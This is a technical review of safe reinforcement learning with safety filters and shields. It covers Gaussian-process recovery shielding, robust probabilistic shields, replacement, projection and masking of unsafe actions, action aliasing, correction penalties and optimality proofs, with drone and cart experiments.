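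Berkenkamp and colleagues compare this learner with a hypothetical one that starts from the same safe set and knows the effects of actions there to within ε. They prove that, with high probability, their learner explores at least as much as the hypothetical one after a finite number of measurements, and never leaves the true region of attraction. Halving ε takes at least four times as many measurements. The chosen Lyapunov function determines the shape of the certified region, so a safe state that doesn't fit this shape stays outside the region no matter how much data the learner collects.

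The simulation started with a pendulum model that underestimated the mass and ignored friction. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown, control had improved greatly, and the pendulum had never fallen. This practical version loses the guarantee on exploration, and its confidence intervals hold for each state separately rather than for all states together. It also checks a grid of states, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the pendulum has only two.

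### Two costs of avoidance

A learner that avoids danger can lose reward in two ways. The filter may block a safe action because it has too little data about that action, which then prevents the learner from collecting the data. Good behaviour may also lie outside the region that the designer can certify as safe. For example, the cart with the region d ≥ v²/2 brakes at twice the necessary distance. More trials would not change this, because the region does not depend on data.

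One can measure how much reward the learner loses to missing information by giving the filter the true dynamics and seeing how much the reward rises. The remaining loss comes from the certification method or from the safety requirement itself, since some reward cannot be earned safely.

### Recovery with a Gaussian-process model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the need for an exact model in model predictive shielding. The designer supplies a linear safety controller and a small safe region where it works. The filter learns everything else about the dynamics from data.

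The filter still simulates the safety controller's manoeuvre before each action, but the Gaussian processes predict each state as an ellipsoid, which is larger where data are scarce. The task policy may act only if every ellipsoid contains no failure states and the last one lies inside the small safe region. The permitted risks add up over the run, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, for example, guarantees at least a 90% chance of no failure over 1,000 steps.

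Calculating the ellipsoids directly avoids much simulation. A filter that samples random futures would need about 46,000 of them without a failure at every decision to show with 99% confidence that a step has a risk below 1 in 10,000.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks with five runs each. By the end of training, the filtered learner was safe in every test on all ten tasks. On seven of them, its return was the highest, or tied for the highest, among the methods that were always safe. It committed safety violations early in training because the model did not yet have enough data to estimate its uncertainty correctly. The theorem doesn't cover this early period because it assumes that the uncertainty estimates are already correct.

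In the hardest task, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for staying upright and for hopping forward. The filter overrode the task policy at every step, so the robot collected the full reward of 1,000 for staying upright and none for moving. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the safety controller and the small region they could verify for it. The lost reward is therefore mainly due to the limits of certification, even though they had derived the controller from the simulator's own equations. Because the task policy never acted, it also produced no data about hopping.

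### How many samples a robust shield needs

A shield computed from a finite model needs a probability for every transition. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates these probabilities from samples, puts a confidence interval around each one, and computes the shield for the worst values in the intervals.

Suppose an action leads to a dangerous state with a true probability of 20%, and the risk of eventual failure from there is 20% even with the best behaviour. The action's true risk is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so a limit of 5% should allow it. The shield, however, has to use the upper end of its interval. The table shows the risk it calculates if exactly a fifth of the samples lead to the dangerous state:

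| Samples of this action | 95% confidence for this interval alone | 95% confidence for 1,000 intervals together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 17% |
| 100 | 5.8% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| 10,000 | 4.2% | 4.3% |

A shield that requires all 1,000 intervals to be correct simultaneously still blocks this safe action after 1,000 samples, and allows it only with more data.

Samples alone can never prove that an outcome is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. If the minimum is 1%, about 370 samples with the same outcome are enough to rule out any other outcome with 95% confidence.

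Their shield also prevents risk from building up over a run, which can happen when limits apply to each decision separately. The learner starts with a budget for the total probability of failure. Each action divides the current budget among the possible next states, and the shield allows the action only if the worst-case average of the new budgets is no greater than the current one. They prove that every policy the shield allows meets the overall limit if the intervals contain the true probabilities.

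The shield was tested in six simulated environments with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The colour-bomb grid has 225 squares and five actions, so 20,000 samples for each combination add up to 22.5 million. With too few samples, the intervals in one version of Pac-Man were so wide that no shield could meet the safety limit. With more samples, the shields met their limits, and the rewards approached those of a shield built with the true probabilities. Most of the reward lost with few samples was therefore due to missing information.

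Shields based on estimates without intervals often earned high rewards but often failed to meet the safety limit when there were few samples. The main evidence that the robust shields met their limits is the proof, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a limit as strict as 99%. The samples came from a simulator that could start from any state. This removes the danger of gathering data, but many machines have no such simulator.

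### Exploring beyond the shield

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and that collects all its data by acting. A Q-learning policy acts under a shield, which restricts the actions it can take. The system counts the outcomes and, every 1,000 episodes, recomputes the shield from updated intervals for the transition probabilities. The shield allows an action if the system can then stay safe for 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the highest available.

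At first, the intervals are so wide that almost every action looks unsafe, so the shield mostly uses this fallback rule. In four of the five test environments, one or two updates were enough for the 95% rule to take over most of the time. The exception was aircraft collision avoidance, where the learner also had to predict another plane's random movements. The intervals with a formal statistical guarantee needed more data and sometimes never became precise enough. The default method updates its intervals faster but has no such guarantee for a finite amount of data.

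Brorholt and colleagues found that this loop can get stuck, because the shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one the learner has hardly tried. They therefore let the learner ignore the shield when it explores, which it does in 5% of steps by picking at random from all available actions. When they restricted exploration to the actions the shield allows, the learner missed better routes in two of the five environments.

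A pessimistic shield doesn't always produce a safer policy. In the aircraft task, the learner found an imperfect route and then collected more data about it. This narrowed the intervals along that route, so it looked safer than alternatives the learner had hardly explored. The shield then kept the learner on that route, even though a safer one may have existed.

The gravity environment shows what missing information costs. The learner earns reward by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later ones are riskier. The table compares the final policies, averaged over 100 runs. The lookahead is the number of steps for which the shield requires safety:

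| Shield | Lookahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities | 100 steps | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned probabilities | 6 steps | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Learned probabilities | 50 steps | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Learned probabilities | 100 steps | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Learned probabilities | 200 steps | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With the true probabilities, the shield lowers reward by about 10 points compared with no shield. The unshielded policy failed in almost every episode, so much of that reward was never available safely. At the same lookahead and a similar level of safety, having to learn the probabilities lowers reward by another 11.6 points. Shortening the lookahead to 50 steps reverses nearly all of that second loss but roughly triples the share of unsafe episodes.

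## How overriding actions changes what the agent learns

A safety filter protects the machine, but it also changes the data from which the task policy learns. When the filter overrides an action, the reward and next state result from the action the machine executed, not the one the policy proposed. Depending on how the designer handles this mismatch, the policy may learn faster than it would without a filter, come to depend on the corrections, or not learn at all.

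### Replace, project or mask

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to deal with an unsafe action: replacement, projection and masking. Suppose the braking cart is 4.59 m from the wall, moving at 4.2 m/s, and the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². The cart's acceleration can be anything from −2 to 2 m/s², but only values from −2 to about −1.1 m/s² keep it in the largest safe region.

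Replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposal:

executed a = proposed a if it passes the check, otherwise ψ(s)

The rule ψ can be a safety controller, which here brakes fully at −2, or it can pick a safe action at random, such as −1.6.

Projection finds the nearest safe action:

executed a = the safe action â with the smallest ‖â − proposed a‖

For the cart this is −1.1. The safety layer, barrier filters and predictive safety filters all use projection.

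Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. With discrete actions, the filter sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest:

masked π(a | s) = π(a | s) / (total probability of the safe actions in s)

Suppose the robot on the platform chooses north with probability 0.1, south with 0.2, west with 0.2, and east, which would take it over the edge, with 0.5. Masking east changes the other three probabilities to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Replacing east with a random safe move changes them to about 0.27, 0.37 and 0.37, because it divides east's probability equally among them.

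In Q-learning, the mask must also apply to the update, which uses the highest entry among the moves in the next square. The robot never tries the masked move, so its entry stays at the initial value of zero. If the reward is −1, γ is 0.9 and the best safe move in the next square has an entry of −3, the correct target is −1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.7. An update that includes the masked move uses zero instead of −3 and gives a target of −1, which makes squares beside the edge look better than they are.

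With continuous actions, masking can squeeze the whole action range into the safe range:

executed a = safe min + (a − min) × (safe max − safe min) / (max − min)

For the cart, an output of 2 becomes −1.1, 0 becomes −1.55, and −2 stays −2. Krasowski and colleagues proposed this formula only for safe sets that are boxes with the same centre as the full action range. The cart has no such set in this state, because any range centred on zero includes coasting, which is unsafe. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends masking to convex safe sets of other shapes. Two of its three methods did best on four benchmarks. One of these, the ray mask, moves each action along a straight line towards the centre of the safe set.

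Replacement works for both discrete and continuous actions. Projection needs a distance between actions, which discrete actions often lack. For example, north is no nearer to east than south is. Masking is easiest with a short list of discrete actions, since the filter can check each one. With continuous actions, masking requires a description of the whole set of safe actions in every state, whereas replacement by a safety controller requires only one safe action.

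The agent also explores differently under each method. If the cart's policy chooses uniformly between −2 and 2, projection executes −1.1 about 78% of the time and brakes harder only in the remaining 22%. Krasowski and colleagues add that projecting to the border can leave few safe actions at the next step. This happens to the cart, which has to brake fully after braking at −1.1.

### Which action to record

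The designer must choose which action to store with the reward and next state. Suppose the cart's policy proposes 2, the filter brakes at −1.1, and the reward is −0.5. If the learner stores the proposal, it records that proposing 2 in this state earns −0.5, which is true as long as the filter stays on. If it stores the executed action, it records that braking at −1.1 earns −0.5, which is true with or without a filter. The learner can also store the proposal with a penalty subtracted from the reward, or store both the penalised proposal and the executed action.

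On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), need to record the proposed action. They learn only from actions that the current policy has just chosen, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. Suppose the robot's policy proposes east, which leads over the edge, the filter substitutes west, and the outcome is worse than expected. If the algorithm records west, it makes west less likely and other moves, including east, more likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If it records east, it correctly makes east less likely.

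Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions that another policy chose, so they can train on records of either the proposed or the executed action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, a network that estimates future reward, on the executed action. It argues that the critic otherwise assigns outcomes to actions that the machine never carried out.

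In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) prefer to train on the proposed action rather than the executed one, even with an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC improves its policy using the critic's estimates for the actions the policy proposes. A critic trained only on executed actions has no data about unsafe proposals, so its estimates for them can be arbitrary. In their setup, training on executed actions also required running the filter for every action in the update, which made training about six times slower.

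### When different proposals have the same result

Recording the proposed action creates a different problem. In the cart's state, proposals of 2, 0 and −1 all lead to the same executed action, −1.1, and so to the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. An accurate critic gives all three proposals the same value. The policy improves by moving towards higher values, so it has no direction to move in when the values are equal.

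In a quadrotor simulation, 50 policy updates using a critic trained without a safety filter led to the best safe action. With a critic trained on filtered data, the proposed actions never reached the safe set, and projecting them onto it did not give the best safe action.

Designers can also build the filter into the policy, rather than treat it as part of the environment, and calculate how a change in the proposal affects the executed action. Aliasing affects this calculation too. If a limit cuts the proposal (1, 1) to (0.5, 1), a small change to the first number has no effect on the executed action, so the update contains no information about that number. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm in this design than when the filter was part of the environment, but that with suitable corrections this design worked as well or better in a range of tasks.

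Aliasing can stop learning. Kushwaha and Biron trained SAC with a barrier filter on two cart-pole tasks, and 4 of 10 runs never learned. The failed runs had returns between 8 and 32, while the others had returns of about 136. In one failed run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

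### Penalties for being corrected

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

reward for learning = reward − w × ‖proposed a − executed a‖²

With w = 0.3, the cart's policy is penalized about 2.9 for proposing 2, 0.36 for proposing 0, and only 0.003 for proposing −1. The executed action is the same in all three cases, but the penalty encourages the policy to propose actions closer to the safe range.

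With a penalty of this kind, all four of Kushwaha and Biron's failed runs reached returns between 134 and 137 with no violations, but a penalty about three times as large restored one run only partially. The choice of recorded action also mattered, since 1 of 10 runs still failed to learn with the penalty when the critic was trained on executed actions.

Unlike a penalty for failure, a correction penalty applies as soon as the policy proposes an unsafe action, and it grows the further that action is from safe. But it changes what the policy maximises. If the filter is too cautious, the policy is penalised for proposing safe actions, and a large penalty weight can push it away from the safety limits even where the best behaviour is close to them.

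For this reason, *FAITH* (2026) puts no safety term in the task policy's reward. The policy trains with the filter on and adapts to the filter's corrections only through their effect on the task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that training with a suitable filter need not reduce final performance.

### Starting only in certified states

Simulators often start each training episode in a random state, and some of these states are irrecoverable. On the track of squares, 10 of the cart's 28 non-failure states are irrecoverable, so if each episode started in one of the 28 uniformly at random, 36% of episodes would fail whatever filter was used.

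Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use the filter to select the starting states. They draw a state at random and check whether the predictive filter can find a plan that ends in its terminal set. If it can't, they draw again. This avoids computing the whole set of recoverable states, but it may reject some states from which a better filter could have recovered.

### The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues

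Krasowski and colleagues were the first to compare replacement, projection and masking on the same tasks. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to hold a quadrotor, which could move only in a vertical plane, at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms: PPO with discrete actions, PPO with continuous actions, DQN, SAC and TD3 (an improved version of DDPG). They trained each combination ten times, and all the filters used the same precomputed safe region.

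None of the filtered learners ever violated the limits. Most of them also learned the pendulum task almost perfectly, so the quadrotor shows the differences more clearly. The table averages the results of the trained policies over the five algorithms. Rewards closer to zero are better, and "overridden" is the share of steps in which the filter changed the action:

| Method | Reward | Overridden | Reward with penalty | Overridden with penalty |
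|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a random safe action | −0.18 | 8% | −0.16 | 6% |
| Replace with the safety controller's action | −0.23 | 20% | −0.19 | 4% |
| Project to the nearest safe action | −0.24 | 37% | −0.21 | 24% |

Random replacement did best on average, and the penalty improved all three methods. Without a penalty, replacement by the safety controller was hardly better than projection, so the advantage came mainly from choosing the replacement at random. Results also varied widely between algorithms. With projection, the penalty cut overrides from 46% of steps to 2% for discrete PPO, but only from 52% to 49% for SAC. With masking, rewards were −0.15 for DQN and −0.16 for TD3, but −0.43 for continuous PPO.

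Without a filter, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC never learned to control the quadrotor. Their rewards were between −0.86 and −0.90, and their violation rates were at least 94%. But discrete PPO reached a reward of −0.11 without a filter and had no violations in the final test, so filtering was not always necessary for good performance.

The benchmark also supports the rule about what to record. These are the results for random replacement without a penalty, with the share of overridden steps in brackets:

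| Algorithm | Type | Proposed action recorded | Executed action recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | on-policy | −0.39 (23%) | −0.43 (86%) |
| PPO, discrete | on-policy | −0.13 (2%) | −0.42 (82%) |
| TD3 | off-policy | −0.19 (12%) | −0.18 (7%) |
| SAC | off-policy | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| DQN | off-policy | −0.05 (0%) | −0.07 (1%) |

When PPO learned from executed actions, the filter still overrode more than four fifths of PPO's proposed actions after training. For the off-policy algorithms, the choice of which actions to learn from made little difference.

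Krasowski and colleagues recommend training on the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and on the executed action only for off-policy algorithms. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive filter, partly because small numerical errors sometimes left their projection problem without a solution. But both of their tasks reward the policy for staying near a balance point well inside the safe region. If the best behaviour is at the edge of that region, a random replacement could be much worse than the nearest safe action.

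### Training a drone with its filter on

The drone task of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues is of this kind, because the figure of eight that the drone has to fly extends slightly beyond its position limits. They trained PPO in simulation with three changes: the predictive filter corrected every action, the policy paid a penalty for corrections, and each episode began in a certified state. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 certified starting states. The highest possible return was 250:

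| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best violation penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

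Training with the filter almost eliminated violations. The few that remained occurred because the filter could exceed the limits, with a penalty, so that a solution always existed. No version violated the limits when tested with the filter on.

When tested with the filter on, the best policy trained with the filter had a return about 7% higher than plain PPO, but only 2% higher than PPO with a well-chosen penalty for violations. The standard deviations were about 14 to 17 points, so the 2% gain is weak evidence. Plain PPO had an even higher return with the filter off, but only by breaking the limits. Training with the filter therefore helps the policy work well with it, which matters if the filter will stay on.

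The policy also needed fewer trials. Versions that combined filtering with certified starts reached 80% of their final return ten times sooner than plain PPO and passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. Plain PPO spends many of its early steps in crashes and other situations that a safe policy would never enter, so it learns little from them about flying the path.

Each filtered step took 11.6 ms instead of 2.3 ms, about five times as long. Reaching a return of 200 with the filter therefore took roughly twice as much computing time, even though it took fewer steps. The relative slowdown is smaller when the steps themselves take longer to simulate. In a more detailed simulator that included the drone's own software, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step.

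Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used this second simulator to train policies for a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, and flew each policy five times around a figure of eight. The best filtered policy had a return of 316.1, 20% higher than plain PPO's 263.5. PPO with a violation penalty reached 311.7, so most of the gain did not require a filter during training. The filter did make training safer, with violations in 6.3% of steps, compared with 14.3% for the penalty and 47.7% for plain PPO.

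Other studies of real and simulated machines found similar results. Qi, Yang and Xia (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances*, compared adding a barrier filter after training with using it throughout. With the filter on throughout, training took longer but caused no collisions, and the drone then followed its path more closely. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter sped up the training of a policy for a drifting car, and the filter's corrections shrank as training progressed. Early in training, large sideways errors ended episodes despite heavy corrections.

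### Chattering

A policy trained without a filter has never had its actions corrected. When a filter blocks an unsafe action, the policy may propose the same action again as soon as it can, which causes chattering.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure this by how much the executed actions vary. They divide each change between successive actions by the step length, then take the square root of the sum of the squared rates. The measure is zero for steady braking. If the cart alternates between 2 and −2 m/s² for four steps of 0.1 s, there are three changes at a rate of 40, and the measure is √(3 × 40²) ≈ 69.

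In simulation with the filter on, plain PPO scored 16.4 on this measure. Filtered training lowered the score to 7.5 with a correction weight of 1 and to 3.8 with a weight of 10. A strong penalty for violations lowered it to 3.2, but the return was only 199.1. On the real drone, the policy with the highest return scored 199.9, better than plain PPO's 237.3 but worse than the 143.8 of PPO with a violation penalty. Filtered training reduces chattering, but a penalty for violations can reduce it as much or more.

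In the simulated tests, chattering also decreased in every version when the filter minimised the corrections to the next two proposed actions together, instead of only the current one.

### Dependence on the filter

When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter, the drone's return with a correction weight of 1 fell from 214.1 to 31.2. The policy had learned to fly with the corrections, much as the filter-only policies in the CBF-RL navigation task did. With a weight of 10, removing the filter left the average return unchanged, but its standard deviation rose from 14 to 50, so some flights went much worse. These policies also violated the limits without the filter.

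Kushwaha and Biron found much less dependence on the filter. When they switched it off on four simulated quadrotor tasks, their policies broke a protected limit in at most 2.1% of episodes on average in any task. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Kushwaha and Biron shrank one reference path to fit within the speed limit and started every episode well inside the limits. Their barrier conditions were close to taking effect in at most 3% of steps, so the policies had little opportunity to come to depend on correction.

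Their experiments also show that a policy learns only the limits that the training enforces. On the two three-dimensional quadrotor tasks, the filter covered only some of the limits. The trained policies never broke the covered limits with the filter on, but they broke one of the others in 6.3% of steps on one task and 12.6% on the other, about as often as unfiltered SAC. Two methods that penalised every violation broke no limits.

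A policy's dependence on the safety filter does no harm if the filter is never removed. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots play a competitive game with the same filter in training and in use, so their task policies can learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. But the filter becomes part of the controller. If engineers later replace it with a stricter or more permissive one, the policy faces corrections it has not trained with.

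## When filtered learning converges to the best safe policy

A policy that trains with a filter adapts to the filter's corrections, but this does not tell us how good the policy eventually becomes. Three claims about filtered learning are easy to confuse:

- The system never fails during training.
- The learning algorithm converges, so the policy eventually settles.
- The policy it settles on is the best of all the policies that never cause a failure.

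Safety during learning, convergence and a good final policy can each hold without the others. A filter keeps the system safe even when the policy acts at random and never converges. On the platform, Q-learning without a filter converges, but the robot keeps falling while it learns. A filter that never lets the cart move prevents every failure, and the learner soon converges, but its policy leaves the cart where it started.

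*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac) proves that with an ideal filter, the first claim holds, any algorithm that already converges still does, and the result is as good as the best safe policy.

### The filter as part of the environment

The best safe policy is the one with the highest expected discounted reward among policies with zero probability of ever failing. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in the largest safe region. Oh and colleagues show that the policies that never fail from any state in this region are exactly those that take only safe actions. Any other policy has some chance of entering an irrecoverable state, from which every policy has some chance of failing.

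Their ideal filter φ has two properties in every state s of the largest safe region:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the proposal a.
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe.

They then treat the filter as part of the world the learner acts in. This gives a new decision process with the same actions and discount factor, but with

filtered P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

filtered r(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

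If the robot on the platform proposes east at the edge and the filter drives it north, "east" leads north from that square in the learner's data, so the learner needs no information about the filter.

The proof has five steps:

1. The system executes only safe actions, so it never leaves the largest safe region, even if the learner proposes nonsense.
2. The filtered problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards. An algorithm that converges on every such process therefore converges on this one.
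3. In the filtered problem, the best value of a state is the maximum, over all actions a, of r(s, φ(s, a)) plus the discounted value of what follows. In the original problem with the safety requirement, the maximum covers only the safe actions. But as a runs through all the actions, φ(s, a) runs through all the safe actions and no others, so the two maxima are equal.
4. With a discount factor below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the best values in the two problems are the same.
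5. With the same filter at deployment, the learned policy executes the same actions as in the filtered problem. If it is within ε of the best value there, it is within ε of the best safe policy.

Suppose that in a square beside the edge, north is worth 3, south 2 and west 5, and the filter replaces east with north. East is then also worth 3 in the filtered problem, so the highest of the four values is 5, the same as the highest of the three safe values.

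This also resolves a difficulty with Q-learning, which requires the robot to try every action infinitely often. Proposing to drive off the edge now counts as trying it, so the robot doesn't have to do it.

The choice of replacement action does not affect the best achievable value. If the filter replaced east with south, the best achievable value would still be 5. Replacement and projection can still give different results in practice, as in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, because they affect how quickly and reliably an algorithm learns.

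### Why the filter has to stay on

If the filter replaces east with west and the learner credits east with the reward for west, it assigns both actions a value of 5. The best policy may then always propose east, and without the filter the robot would drive off the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that unsafe actions can become part of an optimal policy in this way when a shield is used, so the shield has to stay on after training.

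A penalty of 1 for corrections breaks the tie by lowering east's value to 4, while west's stays at 5. Such a penalty leaves the best value unchanged under an ideal filter, because a policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs it. A nearly optimal policy may still occasionally propose an unsafe action, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on in this case too.

### What an over-cautious filter costs

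The theorem requires a filter that intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest safe region. Few real filters meet this standard. Suppose a robot can reach a reward of 10 in 2 steps by crossing a narrow bridge or in 6 steps by a detour. With γ = 0.9, the two routes are worth

10 × 0.9² = 8.1 and 10 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 5.31.

If the bridge is safe but the filter blocks it, the learner loses about a third of the value. It still never fails, and it still converges, because the proof works for any safe region C, not just the largest. But it converges to the best policy that stays inside C, which here is the detour, so more training will not recover the lost value.

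The braking cart shows the same effect. Suppose it starts at rest 12 m from the wall, can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², and has to stop just in front of the wall as soon as possible. The best safe policy accelerates to 4.9 m/s and takes 4.9 seconds. A filter based on the region d ≥ v²/2 makes the cart start braking at 4 m/s, and the trip takes 6 seconds.

An overcautious filter doesn't reduce the reward the agent can achieve, as long as it allows everything that one of the best safe policies does. If the reward were on the near side of the bridge, for example, blocking the bridge would make no difference. But the designer rarely knows such a policy in advance, and so usually can't check whether the filter allows it.

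A shield can block only the actions that are unsafe in its model and still be too cautious for the real machine. The shield for the hot-water tank forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because inflow in the model can reach 2 litres a second. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve would be safe up to 94.5 litres, so the shield rules out safe policies that open it between 93 and 94.5 litres.

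The theorem compares the learner with the best safe policy, not the best policy overall. Suppose the bridge gives way in 1% of crossings. Crossing would still be worth about 8.0 on average, before counting the damage from a fall. But a policy that crosses has a positive probability of failure, so even an ideal filter must block the crossing, and the best safe policy is worth 5.31.

The safety requirement can rule out almost everything the learner could do. For the cart on the squares with unreliable brakes, the best safe policy is to never move. Oh and colleagues consider systems with unknown but bounded disturbances, where the filter guards against the worst case and the learner maximises the average reward.

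### A safe start and a fixed problem

The theorem requires that all training episodes start in the largest safe region. It also requires that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter stay the same throughout.

A changing filter can make the learner's estimates inaccurate because they mix old and new experience. Suppose a filter at first replaces every proposal to cross the bridge with the first step of the detour, and the entry for "cross" settles at 5.31. If the filter later allows the bridge, the correct value becomes 8.1. If the learning rate makes each entry the plain average of its past outcomes, an entry based on 1,000 detours needs 1,000 crossings to get halfway, to about 6.7. Q-learning still converges if the filter changes only a finite number of times, however, because it can start from any table of values after the last change.

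A filter with memory breaks the premise less visibly. The ideal filter depends only on the current state and proposed action, but a latched filter may override an action because of something that happened ten steps ago. The same proposal in the same state can then have different results, and nothing in the learner's input distinguishes the cases. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore add the shield's internal state to that input. For the water tank, this includes how long ago the valve last moved.

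### An algorithm that converges at all

The theorem applies existing convergence guarantees to the filtered problem but adds no new ones. Oh and colleagues name three examples of algorithms with such guarantees: tabular Q-learning, a class of actor-critic methods, and soft policy iteration, an idealised form of SAC. The guarantees depend on conditions on learning rates and on how thoroughly the learner explores, and these must also hold with the filter on. Algorithms that use deep neural networks have no general convergence guarantee, with or without a filter.

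A filter can even make convergence harder for such algorithms through action aliasing, as in Kushwaha and Biron's runs where the algorithm never learned to balance the pole. These runs do not contradict the theorem, because the filtered problem had a good policy that the algorithm failed to find.

The theorem also gives no speed of convergence, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work. It measures performance only by the reward, so a policy that causes chattering can be optimal if the reward doesn't include brake wear.

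### Experiments in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested filtered learning on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive as fast as possible along a circle inside the wall. The learner received 72 sensor readings in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to compute reachability on a grid.

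They therefore trained a safety controller and a margin critic in the simulator for 2 million steps, and built two filters from them. One accepts an action if the critic's value is above a threshold. The other checks an action with a simulated rollout, as in model predictive shielding, which can last up to 100 steps and must end with the car stopped. They then trained the task policy with SAC for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, using five random seeds for each method.

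Rollout-based checking had no violations on either task. The learned critic alone allowed some, but fewer than plain SAC or constrained policy optimization (CPO). On Goal, the two filtered learners and plain SAC ended with about the same return, and CPO eventually caught up. On Circle, the learner with rollout-based checking converged much faster than the others and ended with a significantly higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped more on Circle because driving faster near the wall often leads to a crash, whereas on Goal the shortest path often avoids every obstacle.

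These results are encouraging about safety and final reward, but they test optimality only loosely. The best safe return on these tasks is unknown, so matching plain SAC does not show that the filtered learner reached it. The theorem also cannot explain the filtered learner's higher return on Circle. An unfiltered learner can choose any safe policy as well as the unsafe ones, so its best possible return is at least as high, and plain SAC must have fallen short of that on Circle.

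The filters were not ideal either, since the rollout check depends on how well the learned safety controller brakes, but the check evidently left enough room for good driving. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. Preparing the safety controller took 13 to 20 times as many steps as that training, and on a real car this stage would need its own protection.

### Earlier results that seem to disagree

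Oh and colleagues call it a misconception that filtering limits the performance a learner can reach. Many researchers had assumed this, and Oh and colleagues cite four papers as examples. One of them, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020), observes that projecting a policy's actions onto a safe set guarantees safety, but that the projected policy is not optimal in general if the learning algorithm ignores the projection.

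For example, suppose a robot has an obstacle straight ahead and chooses a steering angle between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Angles up to −0.5 pass safely on the left, and angles from 0.5 pass safely on the right. The left route earns a reward of 7 and the right route earns 4. A policy trained without regard to the obstacle chooses 0.1. The filter projects this to the nearest safe angle, 0.5, so the robot goes right and earns 4. A policy trained with the filter on can learn to propose −0.5, which earns 7.

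The two results are therefore compatible. Gros and colleagues warn about a policy whose training ignores the filter, while the theorem of Oh and colleagues applies to a policy that trains in the filtered environment. Gros and colleagues do not measure the loss from ignoring the filter, which they expect to depend on the problem. They also study how to combine projection with learning so that the projected policy becomes optimal.

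Policy-gradient methods estimate how a small change in the policy would change the return. Even with the filter on, training can fail to account for the projection if the algorithm records the executed action as if the policy had chosen it.

The older view is also right about many filters in use. In the recovery-based shielding experiments described earlier, the one-legged robot never hopped because its filter overrode every action. The theorem shows that such losses come from over-caution or imperfect learning, not from overriding unsafe actions in itself. Oh and colleagues add that earlier studies of optimality under a safeguard, including one by Markgraf and colleagues, did not identify the largest safe region and so could not compare their learners with the best safe policy.

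### Filters that improve during learning

If the filter learns from data, it changes as the policy trains, so the theorem does not cover it. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proves a convergence result for this case in finite problems. The result allows a total failure probability of up to ε instead of requiring zero.

Their safety rules can also depend on the past. In the video game Seaquest, for instance, one rule requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A small automaton tracks such rules, and the learner observes the automaton's state along with the game's, much as it observes a shield's internal state.

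RECREG trains a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of failure. At step t, the filter accepts an action if the estimated risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a budget εₜ. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. The budgets add up to at most ε.

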